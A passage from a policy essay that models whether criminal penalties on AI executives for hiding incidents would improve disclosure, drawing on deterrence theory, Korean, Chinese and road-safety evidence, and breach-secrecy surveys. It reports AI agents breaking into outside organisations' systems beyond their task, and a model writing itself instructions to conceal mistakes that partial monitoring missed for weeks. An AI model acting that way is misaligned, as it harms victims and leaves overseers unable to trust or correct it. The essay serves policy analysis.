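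The executive can also lower q. If Calder's head of security could halve it from 0.2 to 0.1 by deleting the transfer records, her expected loss from hiding the theft would fall from 12 to 6, which is less than the loss of 10 from disclosing it. Without a penalty for hiding, deleting the records would reduce her expected loss by only 1. A larger F therefore gives executives who intend to hide an incident more reason to hide it well. Criminologists call a related pattern restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend rather than whether they do. The existing crime of destroying records partly addresses this problem, but it does not cover an executive who lowers q by telling fewer people.

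### How likely a hidden incident is to come out

Nobody can measure q directly, because successfully hidden incidents are never counted. Criminologists have the same problem with unreported crimes, whose number they call the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that this problem is built into the record of AI incidents, because the company that operates an agent also controls its logs and decides how to label events and when to publish them.

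Outsiders sometimes reveal an incident before the company responsible does. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI named itself as the source. Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. It found agents that, after failing to get data in the ordinary way, probed the data providers' systems for weaknesses. The agents' targets included the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which OpenAI notified in September. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Transluce's data moved the date of the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

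These discoveries should worry an executive who assumes that only his own staff can see what his agents do. But a victim who notices an intrusion may not know whose agent was responsible. When Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, it did not know which company's model had done it. Transluce described three break-in attempts from May and June and tied two of them to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. That is good evidence, but it may fall short of proof in a criminal court. If victims notice half of all intrusions and investigators trace 40 per cent of those to a developer, q is only 0.2.

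An estimate of half may be too high. Hugging Face's security software connected the first signs of the attack but failed to alert the staff on call, and Services Australia did not notice the Medicare intrusion.

Developers also miss incidents. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. In one of them, a model had been writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes, and six weeks passed before a monitor caught it. At Anthropic, a later review found a fourth intrusion that the July scan had missed. These cases show that an executive who decides not to look for incidents has a fair chance of never finding out about them, but they do not measure q, since nobody was hiding the incidents.

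If OpenAI published how many of the organisations it has notified had already noticed something, outsiders might get a better, though still rough, estimate of how often victims detect these events. The sample would still leave out any events OpenAI's search missed.

The chance of discovery, q, also varies with the type of incident. It is probably lowest for the virus test, where it is little more than the chance that an employee talks. If that chance is one in twenty, the threat of prosecution is weakest for the finding that could matter most to the public. Protecting whistleblowers could deter concealment in that case more than a longer prison sentence would.

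Raising the probability of detection, q, from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the required penalty, F, from 40 to 10. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act could raise q at the largest developers. Governments can also run tests themselves, and the developer cannot suppress those results. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs. It had enabled internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the institute could publish both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

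An executive acts on his estimate of q, which may be far from the true value. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic have probably raised executives' estimates at those two companies. An executive at a developer that has never had an incident exposed may still think his will stay secret.

### Whether the company can absorb the penalty

A fine on the company affects an executive mainly through his shares and pay. An executive who owned 1 per cent of a developer with Anthropic's revenue would bear about $20 million of the European Union's maximum fine, but only $10,000 of California's. Very large fines could therefore deter a founder with a big stake without any threat of prison, but they would deter a salaried head of security who owned few shares much less.

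Personal fines are easier to offset. The Gree executives' bonuses were more than 350 times their criminal fines. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's criminal fine if he acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe his conduct was unlawful. Someone who knowingly hid a reportable incident should fail that test, but the company could have paid him generously beforehand and could still give him a job afterwards.

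The company cannot serve a prison sentence for an executive, but it can make one less likely by paying for an excellent defence or accepting a corporate settlement that satisfies prosecutors. Executives will also have noticed that Joseph Sullivan received only probation and a fine for concealing the Uber breach.

### Not looking

The analysis so far assumes that the executive knows about the incident. He could also avoid finding out, by paying for fewer tests or a smaller review of old logs. Suppose that only knowing concealment is a crime, and that an incident nobody has examined has a 0.2 chance of surfacing. The table shows his average loss from an incident.

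| | No penalty for hiding | F = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| He finds it and discloses it | 10 | 10 |
| He finds it and hides it | 2 | 12 |
| He never looks | 2 | 2 |

Without a penalty for hiding, an executive loses nothing extra by looking for incidents, because he can find one, fix the fault and keep quiet. The penalty, F, does what the law intends by making disclosure the option with the smallest loss once he knows about an incident. But he now loses 10 if he knows, compared with 2 if he doesn't. Raising F to 500 would change only his loss from hiding, so the difference of 8 would remain.

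The gap gives companies a reason to look less, but it doesn't prove that they will. It matters only if there is an incident to find. If a review has a one-in-ten chance of finding one, the expected extra cost of looking is 0.8, plus the cost of the review. Developers also benefit from finding faults before they become disasters, which may explain part of what OpenAI was spending on its search. The temptation not to look will be greatest for old records, because the damage is already done and a review would bring mostly bad news.

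The rule on wilful blindness covers some executives who avoid learning about incidents, but it would not cover a decision to fund a smaller testing team with no particular incident in mind.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, identified a similar problem for companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them, spending on internal policing lowers its expected fines by deterring some employees, but raises them by uncovering crimes that the government would otherwise have missed. When the second effect is larger, a heavier fine can make the company police itself less.

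In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico studied companies that avoid checking their own compliance because regulators could use the results against them. They proposed basing fines on how hard a company had investigated, and suggested using signs such as its own disclosures and repairs when regulators cannot observe that effort directly. In Calder's case, a penalty for failing to look would also have to exceed 40 to make finding and disclosing the better choice. The law would then need a standard for how thorough a search must be, which is difficult to set when a review as large as Anthropic's can still miss an intrusion.

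### Making disclosure cheaper

The threshold for F depends on L as well as on q, so the law can also encourage disclosure by reducing L. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) develops the standard theory. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 50 and the authorities catch one violator in five. A violator who keeps quiet will pay 10 on average. If the law lets anyone who reports pay slightly less than 10, violators do better by reporting.

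The discount hardly weakens the deterrent against the violation itself, because a violator's expected penalty is about 10 whether or not they report it. The authorities save the cost of finding people who turn themselves in, and those people trade the risk of a larger penalty for a smaller, certain one.

If Calder's chief executive lost less than 2 by disclosing an incident, but still lost 10 if it came out by other means, he would disclose it without any extra penalty for hiding. He would also have no reason to avoid looking for incidents.

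AI incidents fit the theory imperfectly. It assumes that violators know what they have done, but Anthropic did not know until it read its transcripts. In addition, the government can reduce only part of L. It can waive a fine, but it cannot stop customers from leaving or a competitor from launching first. Confidential reporting would reduce those losses, though it would not help a hospital that needed to change its passwords unless someone also told the hospital.

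### Punishing the harm instead of the hiding

Several proposals from 2026 would punish something other than concealment. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish prohibited AI development with up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. Two others are more relevant to incidents because they would punish harm that an AI system causes.

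Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it.

The bill would amend the federal hacking statute to cover break-ins by AI agents. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists the main terms. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives could face jail.

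"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so Calder could be guilty over the hospital break-in even if nobody at Calder intended or expected it. Hawley's own description was narrower. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he spoke of recklessly made products and gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposed an offence for companies rather than executives, modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

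1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The accused company developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Nobody would have to show that the AI system had a state of mind. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a careful developer would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

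Both proposals would fill a gap, but they would also make disclosure legally riskier. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's incidents. He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant’s own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Under existing law those accounts describe very little that is criminal, but under the Hawley-Murphy bill a similar report could supply much of the prosecution's case.

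A report could also be used in later court cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. If courts agreed, each disclosure would make it harder for every developer to plead ignorance. That would push the industry towards better safeguards, but it would also give companies another reason to regret publishing.

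Suppose a harm offence means the chief executive loses 30 instead of 10 by disclosing an incident. At q = 0.2, the threshold for F, the penalty for hiding, rises from 40 to 120. A penalty of 50 used to be enough to make him disclose, but now he would lose 30 by disclosing and, on average, 16 by hiding. Congress could make him disclose again by raising F above 120, but he would then lose 30 if he found an incident and, on average, 6 if he never looked.

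Defenders of harm offences can reasonably reply that they want fewer incidents rather than better reports of them. Liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before releasing a system (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The numbers partly support this argument. With F at 50, the chief executive used to lose 10 from an incident, because he would disclose it. Under the harm offence he loses 16, because he would hide it, so he has 60 per cent more reason to prevent it.

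Slabe expects few convictions and says the aim is to change how the industry works. He also argues that better reporting rules "cannot mark conduct as wrongful". That is true of a reporting rule backed by a small fine, but making concealment a crime would mark it as wrongful, even if other laws dealt with the underlying carelessness.

His defence of reasonable precautions reduces the effect on disclosure. A careful company could report an incident and expect to avoid conviction. It would need good records of its testing to prove its case, which gives it a reason to test and to document the results. A careless company would have the most to fear from reporting, but its incidents may be the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

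Whether prevention is worth the lost disclosure depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that without a harm offence, 100 hospitals would suffer break-ins and all would be told. Suppose also that the offence would prevent 40 of the break-ins but make executives hide the other 60, so that only 12 of those victims would find out. The offence could do more harm than good if most of the damage came later, from passwords that the hospitals never changed. It would be well worth having if each break-in shut down an emergency room, since even a prompt report would come too late for the patients.

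Kaplow and Shavell's discount can encourage reporting while keeping some of the extra incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose the chief executive loses 30 under the harm offence if someone else exposes the incident, but only 15 if he reports it promptly. With F still at 50, he would lose 16 by hiding the incident, so he reports it. He now loses 15 from an incident rather than the original 10, which preserves most of the extra reason to prevent it. But he would still lose only 6 by never looking for incidents.

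## What studies show about personal liability and reporting

No study has measured whether threatening AI executives with prosecution makes their companies disclose more. The closest evidence comes from workplaces and roads, where legislators have changed what a person stands to lose after an accident. The road studies suggest that the more people stand to lose by admitting to an accident, the more often they hide it. There is much less evidence on the effect of punishing people for hiding accidents.

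### What deters corporate crime

The broadest review is *What Works?* by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016). They combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime, and sorted the attempts into laws, punishments, regulatory policies and combinations of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced corporate offending, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations worked more consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues saw this as support for responsive regulation, in which an agency starts with persuasion and turns to harsher measures if a company does not cooperate.

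The review is a reason not to rely on prosecution alone, but it doesn't show that prosecution fails, because a handful of small studies can easily miss a real effect. The reviewers also complained that researchers define "corporate crime" inconsistently. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), by John Braithwaite, a leading advocate of responsive regulation, praises the reviewers' diligence but notes that the studies they found had limits for most of their statistical tests.

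3ie, which grades research for policymakers, has low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review but high confidence in an earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Simpson and colleagues searched for studies in the summer of 2012, so their review is too old to cover the South Korean law described below.

In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people from crime much more reliably than the harshness of the punishment. Most of that evidence concerns policing and ordinary crime, and an executive with a career to lose may react differently. But in 1991 Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared what 410 heads of Australian nursing homes expected from regulators with how well their homes complied, and found that the expected severity of punishment explained little of the variation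 in compliance. Nursing homes are far smaller than frontier developers, though, and probably few of their managers expected prison.

Deterrence can also wear off. Ross, McCleary and Epperlein's *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* tracked crash injuries and deaths before and after a strict 1978 law. The law's effect was notable at first but did not last. Drivers may have learned how rarely the police would stop them. The deterrent effect of an AI offence could fade in the same way if years passed without a prosecution.

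The research on severity is a further reason to doubt that longer sentences can make up for a low chance of discovery.

### Fewer incidents, more reports, truer reports

A law could reduce the number of incidents, increase the share that companies report, or make the reports more truthful. Researchers and politicians often confuse these outcomes because they can usually see only the reports. For example, if Calder's agents broke into 20 hospitals in a year and Calder reported half of the break-ins, researchers would usually see only 10 of them.

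| | Break-ins | Reports | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before a new law** | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| **The law prevents break-ins** | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| **The law makes executives hide break-ins** | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| **The law makes executives file more reports that leave out the worst facts** | 20 | 15 | 4 |

A regulator who counts reports cannot tell the second row from the third, and would see the last row as the greatest success. Cruise, for example, filed its crash reports but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need a second count that the people filing reports do not control. Death counts can often serve this purpose because deaths are hard to hide.

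### South Korea's criminal liability for chief executives

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022. A chief executive or other responsible manager who neglects safety duties, causing a worker's death, faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won.

Few executives have gone to prison. 장 (2026), *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 '집행유예'*, gives court data on the 228 defendants, including companies, whom trial courts had judged by June 2026. The courts sentenced 107 people to prison but suspended 98 of the sentences, so only nine people had to serve time. They fined 75 defendants and acquitted 16. In final judgments, the average company fine was 98 million won, about 2 per cent of the maximum.

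The harshest case followed a 2024 fire at the battery maker Aricell that killed 23 workers. A district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years, but an appeal court cut this to four. The Supreme Court upheld the shorter term in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). A month later, a court gave the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a suspended two-year sentence. Five workers had died at one of its plants since the Act took effect, as 김 (2026) reported in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*.

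Punishment has also been slow. In August 2025, South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, found that 917 of 1,252 cases were still unresolved, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* (2025). The South Korean evidence therefore comes from a law under which executives usually face a long investigation and a suspended sentence. A law that regularly sent them to prison might have different effects.

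Deaths changed little at first. Daeryun, a Korean law firm, describes a slight decline after 2022, to 589 deaths in 2024. The Research Service found no significant decrease except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, most of which the Act did not cover until January 2024. If the Act had caused that decrease, deaths should also have fallen at larger workplaces, which it had covered for longer.

From January to September 2026, 366 workers died, 91 fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest figure since the series began in 2022, according to 뉴스토마토's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026). Deaths fell sharply in construction but rose in manufacturing, which had two major accidents. The government had strengthened inspections and declared a "war" on workplace accidents, so the fall fits the review's finding that combined measures work best. Fear of prison may also have contributed, since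 the Aricell chief executive received his 15-year sentence in September 2025. Because the two changes came so close together, their effects cannot be separated in the national totals.

Companies long spent more on legal defence and compensation after accidents than on prevention, but they have recently raised their safety budgets as their legal exposure under the Act has grown, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). By October 2026 parliament had also approved penalties of up to 5 per cent of operating profit for companies with three or more deaths (최, *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*, 2026).

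Reported injuries are harder to interpret. Construction companies must report every accident to a government database. At the 20 largest builders, reported deaths and injuries rose 12.1 per cent, from 1,666 in 2022 to 1,868 in 2024, while deaths went from 33 to 35 (Daeryun). Sites may have become more dangerous, or managers may have reported minor injuries more fully. Fuller reporting should raise the number of reported injuries per death, and it did rise, from about 49 to 52. But a few more deaths in 2024 would have reversed that change, so it is weak evidence that managers reported more honestly.

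The Act also gives managers a reason to hide injuries. It allows up to seven years in prison for some accidents that seriously injure several workers, while hiding a workplace injury carries at most one year under a separate law. The published figures don't show how many managers have hidden injuries for this reason.

### China's reporting crime and its death ceilings

China has a crime close to the one proposed for AI executives. Since 2006, it has been a crime there for anyone with a duty to report a safety accident to conceal it or report it falsely, if this delays the rescue and the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is normally three years, or seven in the worst cases. In January 2021, managers of a gold mine in Shandong province still took about 30 hours to report an explosion that had trapped 22 miners.

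One failure doesn't show that the offence is useless, because nobody hears about the managers who report on time. No researcher seems to have measured the offence's effect on reporting.

The evidence is better on what Chinese officials did when accident figures affected their careers. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examines a programme that began in 2004, in which the central government gave each province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths of various kinds. Exceeding a ceiling could hold back officials' promotions. The paper found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category.

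Such a break is suspicious because nobody can control accidental deaths precisely. If the ceiling is 100, chance should put about as many provinces at 101 or 102 deaths as at 99 or 100. For example, 30 provinces might report 99 or 100 deaths while only three report 101 or 102. An even split would put 16 or 17 in each group, so about 13 provinces appear to have moved from just above the limit to just below it, a pattern economists call bunching.

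Bunching could have an honest cause if officials close to their limit in December shut dangerous mines for the rest of the year, which would save lives. But closing mines cannot guarantee that the count stops at 100, whereas leaving two deaths out of the report can. The method also detects only manipulation near the limit, so it would miss a province that had 60 deaths and reported 50.

The incentives may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, but the same officials report those deaths, so some of the extra decline could be false reporting too. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman warned that people facing such incentives both make things safer and manipulate the measure. US managers responded similarly to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, manipulating accounts less and changing business operations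 more.

Chinese firms with a former top government official among their senior managers had higher worker death rates and few if any safety inspections, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015). Well-connected executives may therefore worry very little about even a severe statutory penalty.

### Drivers who stay and drivers who flee

A driver who hits a pedestrian faces much the same choice as an executive who learns of an incident. The driver can stay and accept the consequences, or flee and perhaps avoid them, though fleeing is itself a crime. Fatal crashes are also unusually useful for research because the police count the death even if the driver flees.

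*Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) examines what happened when US states lowered the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, in most cases from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent. The lower limit exposed more drivers to punishment if they waited for the police after a crash. The study covers all 50 states from 1982 to 2008 and allows for differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend.

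Deaths in hit-and-run crashes rose by 8.3 per cent after a state adopted the lower limit, while other road deaths did not change. That amounts to about 2.5 more hit-and-run deaths a year in an average state, or 122 nationwide. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 15 per cent, so its direction is more certain than its size.

French and Gumus suspect that some drunk drivers fled because the penalties for drunk driving were often heavier than those for leaving the scene. Until 2013, a driver in Texas risked up to 20 years in prison for killing someone while drunk but only 10 for fleeing. Fleeing also destroys evidence. The driver in a crash that killed a cyclist in Miami in 2012 turned himself in 17 hours later, too late for a reliable alcohol test. Florida then raised the minimum sentence for drunk drivers who flee a fatal crash from two years to four.

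French and Gumus could not confirm this explanation because they had no reliable record of which fleeing drivers were drunk, and no national data on how each state punished hit-and-runs. They also could not separate the effect of the lower limit from that of the tougher policing that came with it in many states. The increase was concentrated in cities and at weekends, as expected if drunk drivers were responsible, but it was about as large by day as by night, which fits the explanation less well. The result also came mainly from the 32 states that lowered their limits under federal pressure, not the 18 that did so earlier.

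An older Mexican study, which French and Gumus cite, suggests that presuming guilt may have a similar effect. Mexican law presumed the driver was to blame whatever the circumstances, and 90 per cent of crashes were hit-and-runs. Slabe's proposed AI offence would likewise make a company prove it had taken reasonable precautions. The comparison is loose, since weak policing could also explain why so many Mexican drivers fled.

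Other researchers have studied what happens when staying at the scene becomes less risky for the driver. In 2015 California began giving driving licences to immigrants without legal status, and issued more than 600,000 in the first year. Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017) found no change in the number of accidents but fewer hit-and-runs in *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?* puts the reduction at about 4,000 in 2015. The 2017 study compares counties with more and fewer new licences, but covers only one state and the first year.

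Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023), in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*, studied fatal crashes from 1990 to 2019. They mainly compared four states that introduced such licences (California, Illinois, Nevada and New Mexico) with two that did not (Arizona and Texas). The licences cut the hit-and-run share of road deaths without significantly changing total deaths. However, six states make a small sample, and the estimated cut varied widely with the statistical method, from 20 to more than 50 per cent. Still, both licence studies found that more drivers stayed at the scene and that accidents did not increase.

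Drivers with the licences were still responsible for crashes they caused, but they no longer faced the danger that waiting for the police might lead to prosecution for driving without a licence, or even deportation. An executive who reports a break-in can face a similar problem if the report also exposes poor testing or an earlier false statement.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The hit-and-run results apply best to Calder's hospital case. The hospital may find evidence of the intrusion, as police find a body after a hit-and-run, but someone would still have to trace it to Calder. The results apply less well to the virus test, which leaves no evidence for outsiders to find.

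Executives usually have days to decide whether to report an incident and can consult lawyers, while a driver decides within seconds whether to flee a crash, often drunk and frightened. A clear criminal threat should therefore be more effective against executives, but the extra time and advice also help them find safer ways to keep an incident quiet. Interviews with breach lawyers and surveys of security officers are more direct evidence of that behaviour than crash statistics.

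The Korean Act and the lower alcohol limit both punish the underlying danger, so they are better guides to the Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents than to an offence of concealment. They support the concern that punishing harm without also punishing concealment encourages people to hide it. To test a concealment offence, researchers would need data from states that raised the penalty for fleeing without changing the penalty for drunk driving. French and Gumus could not isolate the effect of such a change, though they recommend designing the two penalties together.

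The small number of frontier developers could make enforcement easier. South Korea has to inspect a vast number of workplaces, and the number of offences its inspectors uncovered themselves halved in three years (정, *[단독] 산업안전감독관 늘린다는데…자체 범죄인지 3년 사이 반토막*, 2026). The drop could reflect better compliance or weaker detection. An AI regulator could keep staff at every major developer, which would raise the chance of discovery far more than Korean inspectors can.

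The same small number makes the effect of a law very hard to measure. If five developers together report about 50 incidents a year, a change as large as the one French and Gumus found would be about four incidents, while chance alone would commonly move the total by seven. Bunching would be just as hard to see in a few dozen test results. Researchers would learn more by starting with incidents that outsiders had found independently and checking whether the developer had already reported each one, how quickly, and how accurately.

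## Chilling effects and defensive secrecy

A chilling effect occurs when a law deters people from lawful and useful work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. With defensive secrecy, the work goes on but the company avoids leaving evidence of it, for example by asking testers to report their findings by phone. Both leave outsiders knowing less and can happen without anyone breaking the law. If a test was run, investigators can sometimes learn its unwritten findings by questioning the people who knew of them, which is impossible if the test never took place.

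| Response to liability | Example at Calder | What would show it was happening |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer or narrower tests** (chilling effect) | Calder stops testing whether novices can make a virus with its model's help | Outside testers keep finding dangers that Calder never tested for |
| **Capable people refuse safety posts** (chilling effect) | An experienced security chief turns down a job that involves signing incident reports | Such posts stay vacant longer, or their pay rises faster, than similar jobs without the signature |
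| **Vague wording** (defensive secrecy) | A write-up says an agent showed "unexpected network activity" when it broke into a hospital | Write-ups describe less than the agents' own transcripts do |
| **Fewer people told** (defensive secrecy) | Four people learn of the break-in, and a team running similar agents is not among them | The same fault recurs in a team that nobody warned |
| **Investigations run through lawyers** (defensive secrecy) | Calder's law firm hires the investigators and asks them to report orally | Written reports become rarer, and those that exist mostly flatter the company |
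| **Short retention of logs** (defensive secrecy) | Calder deletes agents' transcripts after 30 days | Retention periods shorten after the law passes, with no change in privacy rules or storage costs |

Deleting transcripts could be the most damaging form of defensive secrecy, because Anthropic found its three intrusions by reading old transcripts. But a company may also delete them to protect customers' private data, and most other signs of defensive secrecy can have innocent explanations.

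A fall in reported incidents could mean less harm or less reporting. The count also depends on how widely people use the systems, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. California can separate these influences for self-driving cars because companies testing them must report collisions and the state records the miles the cars drive. Nobody publishes an equivalent count of the work that AI agents do.

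### How lawyers keep findings out of writing

The best evidence of defensive secrecy comes from data breaches. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. If a law firm hires the technical investigators, their findings may also be covered. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022 to learn how companies seek this protection.

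None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers blamed a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. One of these lawyers used to obtain written reports in about three-quarters of cases and now goes without them in at least three-quarters.

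Lawyers also softened the reports that investigators did write. One asked investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs, and kept recommendations out of reports because a client who followed three of nine recommendations could be sued over the other six. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers said they were least likely to commission a report when a company's security had been very poor.

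The secrecy also hurt the companies. Lawyers often restricted strategic discussions to a few decision-makers, and the engineers who knew the systems best had to leave calls after answering questions. Investigators said that without a written report, technical staff struggled to get funding for repairs or to check later whether anyone had made them.

Testing before a breach was much less affected. Almost everyone interviewed thought that legal worries had little influence on it, even though privilege rarely covers such tests. Some lawyers toned down the results, and one told a security firm to leave a very negative assessment in draft, but companies kept testing to avoid being hacked. The interviews show a lot of defensive secrecy and little chilling effect. AI companies may be more easily deterred from testing, because a security test protects the company that pays for it, while testing whether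 a model can help someone make a virus mainly protects other people.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also suspect that some law firms exaggerate the value of privilege to keep control of a profitable business. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports compatible findings, but it is not independent confirmation because the same three researchers co-wrote it and it also draws on 69 interviews.

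The lawyers were mainly worried about civil lawsuits, and a law against concealment would change their calculation. Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so Calder would have to report the hospital break-in even if its lawyers had run the whole investigation. Secrecy could also become a legal risk. According to Dwyer, prosecutors at Sullivan's trial repeatedly read out messages in which he wanted information about the Uber breach "tightly controlled". Breach lawyers routinely recommend much the same thing. An executive who feared a concealment charge would have a reason to tell more colleagues, starting with the general counsel.

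Dwyer expects the Sullivan case to make some executives hesitate before calling the FBI. A company that voluntarily reports a breach rarely has all the facts yet, and its executives may fear that prosecutors will later accuse them of hiding the rest.

### What security officers say

Surveys show that security officers worry about personal liability, but they don't show how that worry affects disclosure. Splunk, which sells security software, reported in *The CISO Report* (2026) that 78 per cent of 650 chief information security officers were concerned about their own liability for incidents, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. The survey ran in July and August 2025, according to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026). The SEC has since dropped its case against the security chief of SolarWinds, so the worry may have eased.

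BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, paid for a July 2024 survey of 400 security decision-makers in Britain and the United States. According to BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024), 49 per cent thought the possibility of prosecution after a cyberattack would improve accountability and transparency. But 34 per cent saw a no-win situation, in which security leaders face trouble at work if they report failings and prosecution if they don't.

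The evidence that capable people refuse the job is weak. Although 70 per cent of BlackFog's respondents said stories of personal liability had lowered their opinion of the role, only 15 per cent thought such liability would deter people from taking it. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Execs Get Insurance, Legal Counsel Perks Amid Higher Risks* (2025) reported a finding by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search that pay growth for security chiefs slowed from 8.4 to 6.7 per cent in 2025. A shortage of willing candidates should have pushed pay up faster. Employers may have offered protection instead, since the share of security chiefs covered by directors' and officers' insurance rose from 40 to 70 per cent. But insurance cannot protect anyone from prison, so a criminal law could deter more candidates than these figures suggest.

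In a survey by the internet services company Fastly, 93 per cent of organisations had changed policies in the previous year because of concern about security chiefs' liability. Forty-one per cent gave the security chief a bigger role in board-level decisions, and 38 per cent scrutinised disclosure documents more closely. Closer scrutiny could make disclosures more accurate or merely vaguer. Fastly's own security chief attributed the changes largely to regulators' case-by-case approach to incident disclosure, according to Fortune (2025).

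*How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* is a survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives. To protect themselves, 27 per cent of respondents let lawyers, compliance staff or others outside security determine when a breach had officially occurred. An AI company that did the same could argue that California's 15-day reporting period does not start until its lawyers decide that an incident has occurred.

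Some security staff say that they have been told to keep quiet. The antivirus company Bitdefender pays for a yearly survey of about 1,200 IT and security professionals. In Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026), 55.2 per cent of those who had experienced an incident in the past year had been told to keep it confidential when they believed the authorities should know. Only about half of the sample had experienced one, according to Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*

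Bitdefender contrasts this with 42 per cent in 2023, but its surveys are poor evidence of a trend. The 2023 survey had about 400 respondents, all from larger companies and partly from different countries, according to Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023). Singapore's rate also fell from 75.7 per cent in Bitdefender's *Survey of 1,200 Security Professionals Finds Over Half Pressured to Stay Silent* (2025) to no more than 57.2 per cent a year later, and a real change of that size in one year is unlikely.

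Employees below the executives can also conceal incidents. In a survey of 200 security leaders by the security company VikingCloud, 48 per cent had not told their superiors about a serious breach in the past year, according to Tech.co's *48% of Cybersecurity Bosses Have Failed to Report a Cyberattack This Year*. If AI companies are similar, prosecuting chief executives who knowingly hide incidents would miss many of the people who hide them.

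### Secrecy at AI companies

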